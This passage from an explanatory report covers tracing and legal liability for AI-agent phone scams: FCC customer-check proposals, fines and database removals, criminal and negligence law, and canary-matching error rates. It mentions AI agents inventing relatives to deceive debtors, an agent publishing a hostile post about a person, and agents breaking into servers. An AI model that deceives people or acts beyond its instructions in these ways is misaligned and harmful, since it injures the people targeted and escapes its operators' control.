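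This makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether it has done enough. Telnyx, a phone company, argued that the FCC had given no guidance on what reasonable checks look like, according to the National Law Review (2026). Lingo's settlement over the fake Biden calls did list specific checks, but they bound only Lingo. It agreed to obtain each customer's legal name, place of formation, business registration number, physical address and line of business, with records to support most of these details.

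The FCC adopted its proposal for stricter checks on 30 April 2026 and released it the next day. The civil liberties groups objected mainly to the information that companies would collect. The FCC also asked for comment on how companies should verify it:

- Every customer would supply supporting records, such as a copy of a government ID.
- High-volume customers would also state what they want the service for and which network addresses their calls will come from. The phone company would check their formation records, their address and whether they have a real business presence, such as a shop or website.
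- A virtual office, a brand-new website or payment in cryptocurrency would prompt a closer look.
- Companies would check a customer again when its traffic changed suspiciously, or perhaps once a year.

The four-year retention period comes from the time limit for penalising spoofing and intentional robocall violations. Banks, whose rules the FCC used as a model, must keep identity records for five years after an account closes.

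The FCC also proposed a base fine of $2,500 for each illegal call when a phone company fails in this duty. For the 3,978 fake Biden calls that Lingo signed with an A, the total would have been:

3,978 × $2,500 = $9,945,000

That is almost ten times what Lingo paid to settle. But the same formula gives only $2,500 for a single well-researched scam call, less than the $3,000 the grandfather lost. Fining carriers per call therefore gives them a strong incentive to watch for bulk campaigns but little incentive to watch for an agent that calls a few carefully chosen people.

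Comments on the proposal were due by 25 June and replies by 27 July, according to Roth Jackson's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding* (2026). The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December. The agency has suggested that any new rules take effect six months after a federal paperwork review and apply mainly to new and renewing customers.

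The checks would stop some invented names but could miss stolen identities, which come with genuine documents. A phone company would have a better chance of catching a stolen identity if it reached the supposed customer through contact details it found independently. A carrier may also check the voice platform thoroughly and still learn nothing about the platform's customers. The FCC asked whether carriers should collect more information when a dialling platform with weak checks is involved, but did not propose an answer.

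### What happens to callers after a trace

When a trace reaches a caller, the phone company usually warns the caller or ends the service. The share of completed traces with either result fell from 84% in 2023 to 69% in 2024, but the ITG's average from late 2021 to the end of 2024 is 73%, so 2023 may have been an unusually good year. The figures combine warnings and cut-offs, which have very different effects, and don't show how many callers opened an account somewhere else.

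The FCC has also removed many phone companies from the Robocall Mitigation Database, mostly for problems with their paperwork:

| Date | Companies removed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 2025 | 185 | Deficient filings |
| 25 August 2025 | More than 1,200 | Deficient filings |
| 2 September 2026 | 14 | Failure to correct filings after an order |
| 13 November 2026 | 8 | Ignored trace requests |

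The two groups in August 2025 came from 2,411 companies that the FCC had told to correct their filings or explain why they should stay. All 185 companies in the first group had appeared in at least one trace, according to the FCC (2025). Many in the second group had also ignored trace requests, but that was not why they were removed, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*. The 14 companies that the FCC (2026) removed in September had also failed to fix their filings. Only the eight providers in the last group lost access specifically for ignoring traces. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that other carriers had two days to stop taking their calls.

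Removing a company for bad paperwork can be quicker than proving that it helped scammers, and it may have the same effect on its calls. Walker found 49 companies that had each received more than five trace requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and left at least 85% unanswered. The FCC removed 31 of them, taking two years on average, and the other 18 were still in good standing when he wrote.

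#### Fines and referrals

The FCC seldom fines callers, and it collects even less often. It issued no final fines under the main robocall and caller ID provisions in 2022 and three in 2023, according to annual reports that Commsrisk compared. In 2024 it issued one, Kramer's $6 million. Neither the FCC nor the Attorney General collected any money under those provisions that year, as the FCC told Congress. (Lingo's settlement concerned the separate rules on signing calls.)

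Between August 2018 and December 2024, the FCC referred ten unpaid fines to the Department of Justice. The department first won a case to enforce one of them in early 2024, according to Wiley's *FCC’s “Spring Cleaning” Initiative Signals More Robocall Enforcement Activity Ahead*. That spring, eight state attorneys general went back to court against John Spiller, whose fine was among the ten, alleging that he had violated a permanent order. Investigators had known Spiller's name for years, so identifying him was no longer the difficulty.

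The one referral the FCC's report lists for 2024 is Kramer's unpaid fine, which is a debt and not a criminal case. That doesn't quite support Commsrisk's claim that the FCC referred just one robocall crime to federal prosecutors that year. Congress also requires the FCC to count the times it gave the Attorney General evidence of deliberate robocall fraud. The FCC answered that it had "coordinated" with the Justice Department on eight matters, involving callers who posed as banks, charities and police, among others. It doesn't say how many led to charges.

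Sometimes the FCC can only publicise a name. In May 2024 it designated a group it calls Royal Tiger as a threat to consumers. The group included people and companies in the US, Britain, India and the United Arab Emirates. Phone companies can use the designation to watch for the group, but it is not itself a fine or a conviction.

These figures don't measure deterrence directly, because nobody counts the people who gave up on a scam for fear of being traced. The FTC, state attorneys general and federal prosecutors also bring cases. But a malicious caller in 2024 had little reason to fear paying an FCC fine, and losing a phone account matters little to somebody who can open another. The debt-collection firm has more to lose because it has an office, a reputation and assets that a court can reach. Tracing may therefore deter careless operators much more than malicious ones, even when it identifies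 both.

### Who is legally responsible for the agent?

Suppose the owner now admits that the agent was hers, but says she never told it to impersonate anyone. Criminal law usually requires both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that using an AI agent would not help her if she had ordered the deception. If the agent had come up with the deception itself, prosecutors would have more trouble, because most offences require a defendant to have known what was happening. But she couldn't protect herself by refusing to read complaints, since courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

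Some crimes require only recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Older cases suggest how courts might apply this to an agent that departs from its instructions:

- **A self-driving car.** An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty.
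- **The Ford Pinto.** Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and chosen to save money. The jury acquitted the company.
- **Two dangerous dogs.** Marjorie Knoller's dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings to muzzle and train them. A jury convicted her of crimes including second-degree murder. California's highest court later held that this kind of murder requires awareness of endangering someone's life.

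Knoller's dogs are the closest comparison because they attacked without her ordering it. Her case depended on what she knew and what she did about it. By that reasoning, the agent's owner would be in a much worse position after a tenth complaint about invented relatives than after the first. The operator of MJ Rathbun would also have to account for leaving the agent running for six days after it published a hostile blog post about Shambaugh, though such a post doesn't endanger a life.

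#### Negligence

A victim can sue for negligence without proving intent to harm. In general, the victim has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused their loss. The best-known case involving AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's website chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot, which it described as a separate entity. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and found it liable for negligent misrepresentation.

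The debt-collection firm would be very unlikely to succeed with the argument that failed for Air Canada. But that case is a limited precedent, because it concerned a chatbot on the company's own website and the customer knew from the start which company to sue. It is harder to judge what an operator should have foreseen when its agent acts unexpectedly elsewhere. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for instance, OpenAI's earlier alerts about its agents would be relevant to a negligence claim, because they bear on whether staff could have anticipated an attack on another company.

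US companies can also be criminally liable for what their employees do at work, if the employees acted at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court established this in a 1909 railway case. Just Security suggests that courts may have to decide whether an AI agent's acts fall within the scope of its "employment". Inventing the granddaughter could meet both conditions, since the agent was collecting money for the firm. But the rule was made for human employees, who can have a guilty state of mind. It is unclear whose state of mind a court would examine when an agent acted alone.

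#### Vendors and other intermediaries

The model vendor and the phone company are less directly connected to the harm. To convict them of aiding a crime, prosecutors generally have to prove that they intended the crime to succeed. Two prosecutions show how much proof of intent matters.

Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules. Its chief executive pleaded guilty, and juries convicted other officers. FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court took a similar view of civil liability for aiding terrorism, requiring "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation".

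A vendor that sells a general-purpose model to everyone resembles FedEx, even if it knows some customers are scammers. It would be more like Backpage if it removed safeguards for those customers or taught them how to avoid detection. A vendor that ignored specific, credible warnings of serious harm might also face charges based on its own recklessness, but Just Security considers that risk low for now.

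Phone companies face a stricter rule for telemarketing. A company violates the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule if it substantially helps a customer and "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the customer is deceiving people. The Anti-Robocall Multistate Task Force (2025) cited this standard in a notice to the phone company Whisl. Prosecutors would not need to prove that Whisl wanted a scam to succeed.

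Trace requests are therefore useful for more than finding the caller, because each one makes it harder for a phone company to argue later that it didn't know about a bad customer. Canary requests could have the same effect on model vendors, but the telemarketing rule wouldn't cover an agent that published a defamatory post or broke into a server.

### Safeguards before acting on a name

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim usually only has to be more likely true than not. Companies that suspend accounts often have no fixed standard of proof, so the likely strength of their evidence is worth working out.

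Take the search for planted canaries among 100,000 sessions. Under the rule that a session must match in both of two rounds, the search has a 62% chance of finding the right session and produces 0.4 false candidates on average. The share of candidates that are right is therefore roughly:

0.62 / (0.62 + 0.4) ≈ 0.61

Even the right session may belong to a hijacked account. If that happened 7% of the time, which borrows the phone companies' figure for hacking claims, the share that led to the operator's own account would fall to:

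0.61 × 0.93 ≈ 0.57

The other rules give very different results:

| Matching rule | Candidates that are the right session | Also the operator's own account | Chance that the search finds the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.4% | 0.4% | 79% |
| At least two of three rounds | 43% | 40% | 89% |
| Both of two rounds | 61% | 57% | 62% |
| All of three rounds | 99.8% | 93% | 49% |

These are rough estimates that assume independent rounds and no attempt at evasion. They still show that the rule most likely to find the agent would identify the wrong person more often than not. Under the strictest rule, hijacked accounts cause more errors than false matches do, so further rounds would add little, and the investigator would learn more by checking who had logged in.

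The evidence required could then depend on how much damage a mistake would do. A weak match might justify asking a vendor to preserve its logs, which does the customer little harm. Suspending the account would need a stronger match and some evidence that the account wasn't hijacked. An arrest should depend on evidence linking a person to the misuse, such as their written instructions to the agent or their control of the bank account that received the money.

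#### Notice and appeal

The FCC's sequence of notices and orders already gives honest phone companies some protection against being blocked by mistake. A suspected company can argue that its calls were lawful, and other carriers don't have to start blocking its calls until 30 days after a final order. But the process also gives dishonest companies time to move their customers elsewhere.

The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposes faster methods, which would let staff reject a suspicious filing or hold it back before it appears in the register. EPIC supports quick suspension of plainly deficient filings and a longer process for the rest. It would treat ignored trace requests and repeated illegal calls as signs of a plainly deficient filing. Quick suspension seems reasonable for ignored requests, which are easy to verify. Whether a company repeatedly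 connected illegal calls is more open to dispute, so the company should have a chance to answer first.

The debt-collection firm would not benefit from these procedures, because it is a customer, not a phone company. Its carrier or voice platform may be able to suspend it under the contract without a hearing. In its proposal on customer checks, the FCC asks how long a renewing customer should have to prove its identity before losing service, but a customer accused of fraud needs more than extra time. The firm would need to know which calls it was accused of making and when, so it could compare them with its own logs. Someone who had not run the original search should then review the firm's response.

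The platform should copy the logs first, then block outgoing calls if people are at immediate risk, and then tell the firm's owner. A guilty owner who was warned before the logs were copied could delete the agent's instructions. If the logs show that a thief used the owner's key, the platform can issue a new one and restore the service that day, while the police follow the thief's login records to the next account.
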